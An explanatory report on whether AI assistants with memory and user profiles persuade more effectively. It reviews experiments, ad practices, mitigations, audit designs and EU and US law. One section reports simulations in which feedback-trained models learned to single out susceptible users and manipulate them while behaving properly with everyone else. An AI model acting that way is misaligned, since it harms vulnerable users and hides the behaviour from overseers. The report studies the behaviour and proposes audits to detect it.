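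Uptake of advice then rose in every group, and faster in the questionnaire group than in the group without personalization. On the fifth day, estimated uptake was still slightly lower for both personalized chatbots than for the one without personalization. Familiarity had a larger effect than personalization on other outcomes too. Over the days, participants came to find all three chatbots more competent, more useful and closer to them, at about the same rate for each.

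To test reliance, the researchers asked participants on the last day to come up with unusual uses for a household object, with suggestions from an AI. Some of the suggestions were impossible, and participants believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Personalization didn't lead them to accept more of the impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted more of the plausible ones, by about half a suggestion on average. If that difference is real, it is hard to call it harmful, since it is sensible to accept good suggestions.

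The results on disclosure are more relevant to persuasion, because what a user reveals becomes part of the profile used in later conversations. Participants in all groups described their conversations as equally intimate, but the number of personal details in their messages grew faster in the memory group. Over the five days, that group averaged 3.34 details per conversation, compared with 3.04 in the group without personalization, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People may therefore tell an assistant with memory a little more without feeling that they have, and at that rate the profile would grow about a tenth faster.

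Participants rated both personalized chatbots as knowing them much better, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations, so the lack of other effects isn't because the chatbots didn't use the information.

The trial could still have missed small effects. Akbulut and colleagues planned for about 380 people per group, enough to reliably detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, but ended up with about 330. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 0.43 points that personalization added in the UK political experiments would be less than 0.02 standard deviations, far too small for this trial to detect. The trial also lasted only five days, while a real memory grows over months or years, and all five conversations were on related topics that the researchers chose.

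### Explanations that fit the user's background

An assistant could also use its memory to explain things in terms the user already knows. Yazan tested this on people deciding whether a fictional city should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. Experts recommended doing so. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, using the same prepared arguments with everyone.

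Half of the participants got explanations with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies, and the assistant told them it was using their background. Half got a warm tone, with greetings, praise and emojis. Participants rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 before and after, and a larger fall meant the assistant had been more persuasive.

| Assistant | Persuasive effect compared with the neutral, untailored assistant |
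|---|---|
| Tailored, neutral | About 7 points lower |
| Untailored, warm | About 7 points lower |
| Tailored, warm | About 4 points lower, could be chance |

Neither tailoring nor warmth made people trust the assistant more, and each alone made it less persuasive. Yazan suggests several explanations. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words were about the user's background rather than the flood barrier, so they may have diluted the argument. Tailoring and praise may also have looked like attempts to persuade. References to someone's hobbies may have seemed odd from an assistant with an otherwise neutral tone, which would explain why tailoring reduced persuasion less when the assistant was warm.

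The size of the loss is uncertain. With about 100 people per assistant, the experiment could reliably detect only effects about a third larger than the ones it found, and small experiments that find an effect tend to overstate it. Participants' decisions didn't differ detectably between assistants. For each assistant, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

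Yazan's assistant used what it knew about people to choose its wording but not its evidence. The result therefore counts against the idea that personalized wording persuades by itself, but it provides little evidence about an assistant that uses its memory to work out which argument someone will accept. The assistant also referred openly to people's backgrounds, which might have put them off in a way that the subtler approach in the DeepMind trial would not.

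### Predicting who will change their mind

Experiments with live participants are slow and expensive, so some researchers use records of past conversations instead. On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. Researchers can have a model predict from a post and a reply whether the reply will change the poster's mind, then check how much better it predicts when it also has the poster's history on the site.

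In one such test, user histories raised the model's F1 score from 33% to 47%. This score combines the share of people who changed their minds that the model identified and the share of people it picked who had changed their minds. For example, a model would score 47% if it identified 47% of the people who changed their minds and was right about 47% of the people it picked.

The improvement suggests that people's past posts contain a good deal of information about their type. It doesn't show how much a persuader could gain from that information, because the people who wrote the replies didn't have the model's summary of the user's history, and the model wrote none of them. Someone who never changes their mind is easy to predict, but there may be no better message for them. Predictions like these would be most useful for deciding whom to approach, as people's starting opinions were in the UK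 political experiments.

### Persuading simulated clients

Ψ-Bench addresses the question more directly by having language models try to influence simulated clients, which are also language models. Access to the clients' profiles raised the persuaders' scores by 18% on average. Personalization made a much smaller difference in the UK political experiments, where it contributed about a twentieth of a conversation's effect.

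Part of the difference may arise because a simulated client's behavior comes from its profile, so a persuader that has the profile has the instructions the client is following. Real people also act on moods, memories and friends' opinions that no profile mentions. In the running shoe example, a profile that explained about a tenth of the variation between runners provided only about a ninth of the gain from a perfect profile.

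Simulated clients may also follow their profiles too consistently. If the profile describes a woman as cautious and devoted to her family, the model playing her may respond to any argument about her children's safety, while a real woman who fits that description might care more about the price. The persuader is also a language model, so it may associate the same things with the word "cautious" as the model playing the client does, and its arguments may therefore suit the simulated client better than they would suit a real person.

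In the persuasion game with three policy proposals, knowing the target's preferences likewise helped o3 far more when the target was a bot that strictly followed them than when it was a person who had been given preferences to act out. The few people who acted on their own preferences fit this pattern less clearly.

Researchers could make simulations fairer by giving the client more background than the persuader can see. For example, they could build each client from a long interview with a real person and show the persuader only what an assistant might have remembered. They could then present the same arguments to the interviewee and check whether the simulated client had responded the same way.

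### Learning to single out susceptible users

Williams and colleagues used simulated users to study how an AI assistant can become manipulative even when no one sets out to persuade. Companies can train assistants on user feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings. A model trained this way learns to do whatever earns approval, and with some people manipulation may earn more approval than honest help.

In their simulations, the models learned to manipulate users who responded well to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognize them and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. The model had become a sender that adapts its policy to the receiver's type, without being given a formula, a profile or an instruction to do so.

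Behavior like this is hard to see in an average. If an assistant moved 2% of its users by 20 percentage points and the rest not at all, the average effect would be 0.4 points, about as large as the gain from personalization in the UK political experiments. Nothing in those experiments suggests that a small group accounted for the gain, but the average alone isn't enough to rule that out.

The researchers made some of the simulated users susceptible, and these users may show it more clearly than real people do. A model without memory also has to pick up signs of susceptibility from the current conversation. A model with memory might have those signs before the user types anything, as it would with the person whose saved memories show that they rely on ChatGPT because they can't easily see a doctor.

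## Why measured gains are smaller than the model allows

In the shoe example, knowing which runners are doubtful and which are hopeful raises sales by 31%. In the largest experiments on political conversations, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (pp) to an average effect of 9.4 pp, a gain of about 5%. Part of the gap comes from comparing unlike things. It also depends on how much people differ in their response to the same message and how well a profile captures those differences.

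### Sales and opinions

The 31% gain comes from an even split between two invented kinds of runner. If only 10% of the runners were hopeful, the gain would be 6%. The example shows what is possible and is not a forecast.

The model also counts purchases, while the political experiments measured attitudes. Suppose researchers had asked the runners, after the assistant's advice, how likely the shoe was to suit them. Before the advice, the average answer would have been 30%.

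| | Generic policy | Personalized policy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runners who buy | 47.5% | 62.1% | 14.6 |
| Average belief that the shoe suits them | 29.1% | 31.0% | 1.9 |

The effect of the same personalization looks about an eighth as large when measured by beliefs instead of sales. Under the generic policy, a recommendation raises a hopeful runner's belief to 73%, though a sale needs only 50%. The personalized policy raises the beliefs of more of these runners, each to exactly 50%. The extra sales are worth a lot to the shop, but the average belief barely changes.

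Attitude scales can also understate how much yes-or-no answers change. In the field experiment on universal basic income, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12% of its length. On one question, treated as a referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the same conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. At that rate, an attitude change of 0.43 percentage points would shift a vote by about 0.7 percentage points. But attitude changes don't translate into actions at a fixed rate. In the petition experiments described earlier, the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most didn't get the most signatures.

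### The gain from choosing between two messages

Theory and experiment are easier to compare if both use attitudes. Suppose a sender has two messages, A and B, that are equally persuasive on average. For each person, let D be the effect of A minus the effect of B, in percentage points. D then averages zero. Assume it is normally distributed with standard deviation s.

A sender that knows nothing about individuals might as well send everyone B. A sender that knows each person's D switches to A whenever D is positive, and gains D each time. Its average gain is

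E[max(D, 0)] = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.4s

A real sender has to predict D from a profile. If the best prediction has a correlation of r with D, the predictions have a standard deviation of rs, and choosing the message with the higher predicted effect gains about 0.4rs. With s = 3 pp, the gain is 0.36 pp at r = 0.3, which is close to the gain in the UK experiments, and would be only 1.2 pp even with a perfect profile (r = 1).

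The values 3 and 0.3 are guesses, though, and others fit just as well. A gain of 0.43 pp requires rs to be about 1.1. That could mean people hardly differ (s = 1.1) and the profile was perfect (r = 1), or that they differ a great deal (s = 11) and the profile was poor (r = 0.1). In the first case a better profile would add nothing, while in the second it could raise the gain to as much as 4.3 pp.

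The shoe example gives a large gain because its runners respond very differently to the assistant's policy and the assistant knows every runner's type. Compared with the lenient policy, the stricter one raises the share of doubtful runners who buy by 47.5 percentage points and lowers the share of hopeful runners who buy by 29.2 points. The standard deviation of this effect across runners is 38 points.

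The formula also shows that a profile adds less when the generic message is better on average than the alternative. If B is 1 pp better than A on average, a sender with s = 3 and r = 0.3 should nearly always send B, and the gain from the profile falls from 0.36 to 0.06 pp. The gain grows with the number of messages to choose from, reaching about 1.3 pp with 26 equally good messages whose effects vary independently from person to person. A language model can write any number of messages, but if they all make the same few points, their effects won't differ enough for the choice to matter much.

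### Do people respond alike?

The best evidence that s is small comes from research on political persuasion. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues from a series of randomized trials that people on both sides of politics respond to information in much the same way. For example, arguments for immigration raise support a little among both its supporters and its opponents, and arguments against it lower support in both groups. The two groups' opinions move in parallel, though they may be far apart. Coppock's dissertation (2016), based on 20 survey experiments, found that most such changes lasted at least ten days.

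If message A moves Democrats and Republicans by 3 percentage points each, and message B moves both by 2, then A is more persuasive for both parties. Knowing someone's party doesn't help the sender choose a message, even though the parties disagree about the issue. In the theory, this knowledge has zero value because the same message is best for every type of person.

Coppock argues that evidence rarely backfires. If that is right, a sender can show everyone the same evidence with little risk. The opposing view, known as motivated reasoning, holds that people twist evidence to support what they already believe. A good argument could then make opponents more hostile, and a sender would need to know people's priors to avoid this.

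However, Coppock's results are averages for groups, while s concerns individuals. Half the members of each party might respond best to statistics and the other half to stories. The parties would still move in parallel, and a profile that recorded a person's party but not which kind of argument they respond to would not show this difference.

The results also concern information, which Coppock distinguishes from cues about which group a message comes from or is meant for. Such cues can have opposite effects on different groups. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, describes an experiment by Flores and Coppock in which candidates' ads in Spanish won more support from bilingual voters than identical ads in English, but less from voters who spoke only English. A campaign needs to know only which languages a voter speaks to choose between these ads, and choosing the wrong one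 loses support.

Targeting doesn't guarantee a large gain, even on a subject that divides people in several ways. LSE Impact Blog (2025) describes a test of finely targeted messages about climate policy. The researchers chose climate policy because different groups prefer different policies, which makes it hard for one message to appeal to everyone. The targeted messages still weren't uniquely persuasive.

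### A case where targeting paid

*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger benefit. The study used ads about two policies, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 (an immigration reform) and universal basic income. In the first of its two phases, more than 23,000 Americans either saw one of the many ads or, in a control group, read basic information about the policy. A machine learning model used the results to predict which ad would work best on which people (MIT News, *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*).

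In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned more than 5,000 new participants to the control group or to see one of three things: an ad picked at random, the ad that had done best overall, or the ad that the model predicted would work best on someone like them. The model used one to four characteristics of each person, such as age, party, ideology and moral values.

Across the two issues, the targeted ads were about 70% more persuasive than the best single ad and 200% more persuasive than a random one, according to Druckman. If a random ad has an effect of 1, the best single ad has an effect of about 1.8 and the targeted ads an effect of 3. Roughly two fifths of the improvement over a random ad therefore came from testing the ads, which required no information about the individual viewer.

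The 70% gain can't be compared directly with the 5% gain in the UK conversations because the percentages have different bases. If the best single ad moved opinion by 2 pp, for instance, a 70% improvement would add 1.4 pp, which is only 15% of the effect of an average UK conversation.

Most of the benefit of targeting seems to have come from messages about immigration. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in its summary of the study, reports that targeted messages on that issue were more than twice as persuasive as the best single message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion* notes that both random and carefully chosen messages moved opinion on basic income, but only targeting clearly shifted views on immigration.

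A likely reason is that the immigration ads appealed to different people, while the basic income ads were more interchangeable. Suppose one immigration ad moves Democrats by 4 pp and Republicans by nothing, and another moves Republicans by 4 pp and Democrats by nothing. With equal numbers of each, either ad alone moves opinion by 2 pp on average, and showing each party the ad that works on it moves opinion by 4 pp. If two basic income ads both move everyone by 3 pp, choosing between them gains nothing. Basic income was also a less prominent issue with some appeal in both parties, so party may have mattered less to how people responded. This explanation is a guess, since it rests on only two issues, and some of the difference could be chance.

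The immigration result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of parallel persuasion. If each ad had moved every group by the same amount, no way of assigning ads could have beaten showing everyone the best one. Coppock himself calls the claim that persuasion is parallel for everyone and every message far too broad.

Targeting by one characteristic worked as well as targeting by several, perhaps because the other characteristics had no bearing on how people responded, or perhaps because there was too little data to measure their effect. If 23,000 people were split evenly among the 26 messages that Druckman mentions, each message would have fewer than 900 viewers. Four yes-or-no characteristics would divide those viewers into 16 groups of about 55. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average for a group of 55 has a standard error of more than 3 points, which is as large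 as many of the effects the model has to compare.

This limit may affect political campaigns more than shops. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a platform advertising a product can see who buys it and keep improving its targeting, while a campaign gets little reliable information about votes. A shopping assistant with millions of customers could therefore learn which details matter even if a study with 23,000 people couldn't.

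Targeting also lost its advantage when the researchers simulated a campaign that could choose its issue as well as its message. Targeted ads beat ads chosen without testing, but showing everyone the single best ad worked just as well. A campaign that can pick its strongest issue may already have an ad that is best for most people.

### Strong generic messages and weak use of profiles

Tappin and colleagues chose among finished ads by measuring people's responses. A language model usually has to guess from a profile what will persuade someone, then write the message. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, the 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, tested how well GPT-4 does this. The experiment had more than 8,000 participants and covered digital privacy, renewable energy, NATO and sanctions on China. Some participants read a message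 that GPT-4 had fitted to facts about them, such as their age, occupation, religion and party. Others read a message fitted to false facts, or a standard untargeted message.

Correctly targeted, falsely targeted and untargeted messages were all persuasive, but correct targeting had no advantage over no targeting. According to Gilbert + Tobin, messages based on false facts were about half as persuasive as the untargeted one. GPT-4 must therefore have used the facts in ways that mattered to readers, unless the false ones made its writing worse in general. The more likely explanation is that the untargeted message already contained arguments that suited most people, so correct targeting could add little, while false targeting could make the message less persuasive.

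In an interview about the experiment, *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* (2024), Hackenburg offered two explanations. Targeting by text may not be very effective, or GPT-4 may be bad at it. In support of the second, he pointed out that even the best models of the time couldn't reliably reproduce the range of opinions within narrow demographic groups. Telling a model that a reader is a 60-year-old religious electrician won't help it much if it can't predict what such people think.

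Better use of the same information might therefore help, but in the UK conversation experiments, even models trained with participants' opinions and reasons gained less than 1 pp from them. One reason may be that a profile can predict someone's opinion well without predicting which argument will change it. In the formula, r is the correlation with D, the difference between two messages' effects on the same person. Someone's party may strongly predict their view of immigration but be almost no help in predicting whether they would respond better to an economist or a personal story. The high figures given earlier for predicting votes from demographics are therefore a poor guide to how useful demographics are for choosing a message.

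### How people respond to a committed sender

The shoe example also assumes that everyone follows Bayes' rule and buys as soon as their belief reaches the threshold. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) tested these assumptions in laboratory games with 384 students. In each round, the computer drew a ball from an urn that held one red and two blue balls. The receiver won $2 for guessing the color correctly, and the sender won $2 if the receiver guessed red.

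One version reproduced the case of the prosecutor and the judge. Before the draw, the sender chose how often to report "red" for each color. The receiver saw this choice, and the sender couldn't change it afterwards. In theory, the sender should report red every time the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. A ball reported as red is then exactly 50% likely to be red, and the receiver guesses red two thirds of the time.

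Fréchette and colleagues measured how much information the senders gave by calculating the correlation between the ball's color and the guess that a receiver following Bayes' rule would have made. The theory predicts a correlation of 0.50, but the students' messages achieved 0.34. With the receivers' real guesses, the correlation was 0.22, so both senders and receivers fell short of the model. Some senders seemed not to understand how commitment could help them and acted as though they had none.

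The receivers still behaved systematically. Most guessed red once the probability of red passed a personal threshold. Under the rules of the game, this threshold should have been 50% for everyone, but it varied from person to person. Across the group, the share guessing red rose gradually with the strength of the evidence rather than jumping at 50%. Receivers also understood the sender's incentives. When the sender could usually change the report after seeing the ball, they paid little attention to what the sender had promised.

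Fréchette and colleagues didn't compare senders who knew a receiver's threshold with senders who didn't, so these games don't measure the value of knowing it. But thresholds varied, and an incomplete profile can miss that variation. Suppose the runners' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, instead of all being 50%, and their priors are still 20% or 40%.

| What the assistant knows | Best purchase rate |
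|---|---|
| Neither priors nor thresholds | 30.4% |
| Priors only | 35.0% |
| Priors and thresholds | 65.5% |

An assistant that knows only the priors does best by showing doubtful runners the full scan and telling hopeful runners nothing. This gains 4.6 points, compared with 14.6 in the original example. The gain is smaller because doubtful runners need different amounts of evidence, and the assistant can't tell how much each one needs. If it also knew the thresholds, it could nearly double its sales. The model therefore allows a very large gain from complete knowledge but only a modest one from knowing what people believe, which is roughly all the best-informed chatbots in the experiments knew.

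### Thin profiles and brief contact

Some researchers suspect that experiments so far have been too limited to show the full effect of personalization. Participants typically talk once to an unfamiliar chatbot that knows a few facts about them or their answers to a short survey. People's own assistants are familiar and may remember months of conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion* gives this difference as a reason survey experiments could understate the danger, and tests part of the argument.

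In one study, 3,160 participants used the researchers' assistant for four weeks before any persuasion began. Those who already used another AI could share that AI's written description of their preferences. For the next eight weeks, the assistant in one group slipped arguments against each person's view of basic income into conversations whenever they fit naturally. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants had a single open conversation with a separate chatbot at the end of the study, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

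Long contact didn't make up for weak persuasion. Four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. When the subject came up, the sentences about it totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 words from the AI in the open conversation. Participants in the top third for openings in their earlier chats had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those in the bottom third, but were no more persuaded.

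The study is weaker evidence about detailed user profiles. Every group's assistant could use the same kind of personal information, so the comparison doesn't isolate what that information contributed. Nobody in the study had an open argument with an assistant that had detailed information about them, because the covert assistant had to stay unobtrusive and the chatbot that argued openly wasn't the one people had been using for three months.

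In the 2024 interview, Hackenburg doubted that more intimate details, such as personality or browsing history, would help much if basic facts didn't. But he thought it plausible, perhaps even likely, that targeting would help more in a long conversation, where a model has more chances to use the information. The UK experiments that he and his colleagues published the following year found only a small gain from targeting in conversations. That result is evidence against the idea that conversation alone makes the benefit large, but it doesn't show what a model could do with months of history.

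A direct test would let people use an assistant for several months, then have it argue openly with all of them, using its memory for a random half. If memory increased persuasion by several percentage points, and by more for people with longer histories, the critics would be right that earlier profiles were too thin. If the gain stayed below 1 percentage point even with a year of conversations, the better explanation would be that people respond to arguments in much the same way, or that a good generic conversation already adapts to them well enough.

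Researchers could also look for lasting differences between people that an assistant might learn. They could show each participant statistics on some issues and personal stories on others, then check whether the people who responded best to statistics about pensions also responded best to statistics about nuclear power. A strong pattern would mean that s is large and that a long memory could raise r. Without a strong pattern, what an assistant learned from persuading someone on one issue wouldn't help it on the next.

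Either test would need many participants. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, reliably detecting a gain of 1 pp takes about 10,000 people in each group, or fewer if the analysis adjusts for starting opinions. Few researchers could recruit that many people and follow them for months, but a company that runs a popular assistant could do it easily.

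## Choices for AI memory and user profiling

Knowing more about users helps an assistant persuade them against their interests only if the assistant, or whoever pays for it, has goals the users don't share. The shoe shop, for example, exploited runners' optimism only when it made money from shoes that didn't suit them. Anyone judging an assistant with memory should therefore first ask who profits from the user's decisions. Those who profit now include advertisers at some of the largest AI companies.

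### How companies use chats to choose ads

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US in February 2026, for adults on the free plan and a low-cost plan called Go. By the end of August, the ads were available in more than 40 countries and earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system picks ads to fit the current conversation and, if ad personalization is on, can also use past chats, saved memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Where personalized ads haven't started, OpenAI will ask users to opt in first, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

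Advertisers on ChatGPT don't see users' chats or memories, only totals such as views and clicks. This protects users' privacy, but OpenAI can still use their profiles to benefit advertisers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) describes tools that let advertisers aim for results such as purchases and measure whether they get them. OpenAI can therefore learn which users respond to which ads, which political campaigns can rarely do.

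A more important safeguard is that the ads are separate from ChatGPT's answers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads won't influence what ChatGPT tells users. So memory can help decide which product someone sees, but the model doesn't argue for it. In the e-book experiment, an instruction to argue for sponsored books added 34.4 percentage points to their share of choices, even without a profile. Ending the separation would probably matter much more than giving the ads system a longer memory.

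Meta has used conversations with its AI to choose ads and posts since December 2025. In Meta's (2025) example, someone who chats about hiking then sees ads for hiking boots. Meta doesn't use conversations about topics such as health, religion and politics to choose ads. Users can adjust their ad preferences but can't opt out of this use of their chats, according to Fortune's *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (2025).

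In June 2026, Meta announced that its AI would also use people's activity on other companies' sites to personalize its replies, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*. If Ana had been looking at air purifiers elsewhere, Meta's AI could have that information before she asked about them.

Google doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads, and it promises in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) to tell users clearly if that changes. It may change. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind job listing that points to ads based on Gemini conversations.

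Since October 2026, Google's privacy policy has allowed the company to personalize ads using Gmail and Photos if users have connected them to Search. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026) quotes a help page which says that Google won't base ads directly on a user's inbox or photo library, but may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from them. This distinction offers little protection against persuasion. For example, an inference that someone is about to move house is more useful to a furniture shop than the hundreds of emails it came from.

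### What each measure does to the sender's knowledge

**Seeing and editing memories.** Suppose the shoe shop's assistant has correctly labeled every runner as doubtful or hopeful, and lets runners edit their labels. Hopeful runners can get stricter recommendations by changing theirs to "doubtful". If they all do, sales fall from 62.1% to 47.5%, the same as without a profile. If only one in ten does, only those runners are protected, and the shop keeps 90% of its gain.

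Deleting the label may protect runners less. If most of the people who delete their labels are hopeful, a blank profile suggests that a runner is hopeful. With the earlier numbers, the assistant should treat runners with blank profiles as hopeful if more than 62% of them are. Blank profiles protect better when many people have them for other reasons, such as memory being off by default.

Deletion also has to remove every copy. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, warns that information may stay in a user's Search history after they disconnect Gmail or delete the original email. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, notes that Facebook's privacy policy covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. Users can't easily correct this information if they don't know it exists.

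**Short retention.** A time limit removes the oldest information, which is often the least accurate. Suppose the label for each runner's opinion is correct at first, but each month one runner in ten forms a new opinion unrelated to the old one. After 14 months, the label is right less than 62% of the time, which is too rarely to help the shop. Gemini deletes chats after 18 months by default, which would make no difference in this case. A three-month limit, which users can choose, would protect someone who shops once a year, but not someone who gives the assistant new information every week.

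**Keeping inferred beliefs out of storage** targets the information a persuader most needs, but it achieves little if the assistant keeps the conversations and can infer the beliefs again. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to contain one piece of information. It gave four models 2,400 everyday requests along with a history in which the user had disclosed something sensitive. In one case, a user wanted ideas for a quiet Saturday. A good reply could draw on the user's interest in painting and cycling but would not bring up their gender transition.

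Another model scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how much it used the history without being asked. Average scores were close to 0 when the models had no access to the history. With access, one model scored between 9 and 27, depending on the memory system, and the other three between 51 and 83. Memory systems that retrieved only a few entries passed on the marked disclosure in less than a third of cases. With these systems, the three higher-scoring models could still see related entries and summaries, and they scored above 50.

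Lists of sensitive topics are also a poor way to limit persuasion. They cover religion and politics but not how likely a shopper thinks a shoe is to suit them, and knowing that belief raised the shop's sales by 14.6 percentage points.

**Barring memory from advertising and political persuasion** addresses the conflict of interest directly. ChatGPT could still use a photographer's list of equipment to give advice, but the ads system would have access only to the current conversation. Users can already choose this by turning off ad personalization. The protection is incomplete because the current conversation can reveal much of the same information.

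A rule about political persuasion is harder to write. An assistant that knows its user is a nurse may mention hospital funding when it explains a budget, either because a nurse would want to know or because someone wants the nurse's vote. To separate these cases, the rule would have to depend on the assistant's instructions and training, which outsiders can't see.

Telling users when a reply is personalized doesn't change what the assistant knows about them, so it relies on users to allow for the personalization. The experiments with microtargeted ads and sponsored books give little reason to expect that they will. In the shoe example, hopeful runners already know how lenient the assistant is with them. They lose money because they overestimate their chances, and a label saying "personalized for you" wouldn't correct that.

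Telling all runners that the shoe suits 30% of people who ask about it would help the hopeful ones more. If runners believed it, they would all have the same prior, and the shop would gain nothing from profiling their beliefs. Hopeful runners would break even instead of losing £8.33 on average. But the shop could be more lenient with the runners who used to be doubtful, and they would lose their average gain of £6.25.

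Most of these measures make an assistant somewhat less useful. Without memory, users have to repeat themselves and get more general advice, and short retention causes the same problem for people who return after a long break. Limits on when an assistant brings up sensitive history may reduce usefulness less. Xu and colleagues found that inviting the models to use earlier context made them draw on the sensitive disclosure much more, while ratings of helpfulness stayed about the same. However, they had chosen requests that a model could answer well without the disclosure. Someone asking for help with a panic attack might be much worse off if the assistant ignored their medical history.

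If memory can't be used for advertising, users lose only the relevance of their ads, though there may also be less revenue to fund free access. Of these measures, this one removes the most harmful use of the profile with the least loss of help, if someone can check whether the company complies.

### An audit of added persuasion

Xu and colleagues' method of giving a model the same request with and without memory is a good start for such a check, but it detects only visible uses of memory. A model could use memory to choose the argument most likely to work on a particular person, never mention it, and still get a perfect score, so an auditor who wants to measure persuasion has to measure the model's effect on people.

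The auditor could randomly assign consenting users of an assistant to three groups:

- **Control:** the assistant talks to them about something unrelated.
- **Generic:** the assistant tries to persuade them, without access to their profile.
- **Personalized:** the same assistant pursues the same goal, with access to their real profile.

The profile's contribution is the difference between the last two groups.

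The generic version needs as much preparation as the personalized one. The auditor should try several sets of instructions in a pilot study, including one that asks for facts and evidence, and use the best. In both versions, the instructions should let the model choose its arguments, since a profile can't help with that choice if the arguments are already fixed. Both versions should also use the same model, time limit and message length. A third group could receive messages based on another user's profile, to show whether the personal information matters or only the instruction to personalize.

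The company could run the conversations and give the auditor only the group assignments and results, so no outsider would have to read anyone's memories. The auditor should choose the topics and goals, including at least one product and one political issue, because a profile might help an assistant little when arguing about pensions but a lot when selling holidays.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

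n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's ratings and δ is the difference the auditor wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With σ = 25 points, the formula gives the numbers in the middle column. The last column assumes that the auditor adjusts for people's starting opinions and that these correlate at 0.8 with their final ones, which reduces the numbers by 64%.

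| Difference to detect (pp) | People per group | With adjustment for starting opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 610 | 220 |
| 1 | 9,800 | 3,500 |
| 0.4 | 61,000 | 22,000 |

Detecting 0.4 percentage points therefore takes about 44,000 people in the two persuasion groups, even with the adjustment. That is only about one in 23,000 of ChatGPT's more than 1 billion weekly users. A regulator that wanted such an audit would need the company's cooperation or the power to require it.

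### Small averages and large totals

An effect of 0.4 percentage points would be too small to notice in a single conversation, but it could matter across a population. At the rate calculated earlier from the basic income experiment, personalization that adds 0.43 points to attitudes would shift a vote by about 0.7 points. If 10 million voters each talked to a personalized chatbot instead of a generic one, about 70,000 more of them would change sides, which would change the margin by about 140,000 votes.

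This is only a rough illustration, and few voters would sit through the conversation. Rival campaigns might also cancel out each other's gains. But even a small effect can give a company a reason to personalize. If profiles made ChatGPT's ads 5% more effective and advertisers paid accordingly, the profiles would be worth about $50 million a year at August's rate of revenue.

A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people, as in the earlier example of an assistant that moves only 2% of its users, but by 20 points each. This pattern would barely change the spread of ratings, raising the standard deviation only from 25 to about 25.2. Even an audit with 22,000 people in each group couldn't reliably detect that increase.

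The auditor would do better to decide in advance who might be especially susceptible, such as people who are isolated or who rely on the assistant for medical advice, and recruit more of them. If all of the susceptible 2% belonged to a group that made up 10% of users, the average effect in that group would be 4 points. About 610 people per version of the assistant would then be enough to detect it, even without adjusting for starting opinions. Choosing the right group is difficult because a model may learn to recognize susceptible users by signs no auditor has thought of.

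### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It has also banned systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

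Ordinary personalized advertising is unlikely to meet these conditions, and the Act's preamble says that lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities could matter more for assistants with memory. An assistant might well break that ban if it used a saved note about someone's poverty and lack of medical care to sell them a useless treatment.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, regulates the profile itself. People can get a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have the data erased. If someone objects to a company using their data for direct marketing, including related profiling, the company must stop. Companies generally need explicit consent or another specific justification to use data about health, religion or political opinions, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this also applies to data that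 reveal such things indirectly. An assistant's inference that a user leans left would therefore count as sensitive data, but an inference that the user is optimistic about a shoe would not.

The EU's rules on political advertising, which have applied in full since October 2025, are stricter. Advertisers may use someone's personal data to target online political ads only if the data came from that person and they gave explicit, separate consent. The rules ban profiling with sensitive data even with consent, so a campaign can't use an assistant's record of someone's politics to choose which ad to show them. It is less clear how the rules apply when a chatbot argues for a policy in an ordinary reply that no campaign has paid for.

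The US has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), 36 organizations asked the commission to investigate and suspend Meta's use of chats for ads. The ban on deception also makes companies' promises partly enforceable. If ads did influence ChatGPT's answers, for example, OpenAI's assurance that they don't could be used as evidence against it.

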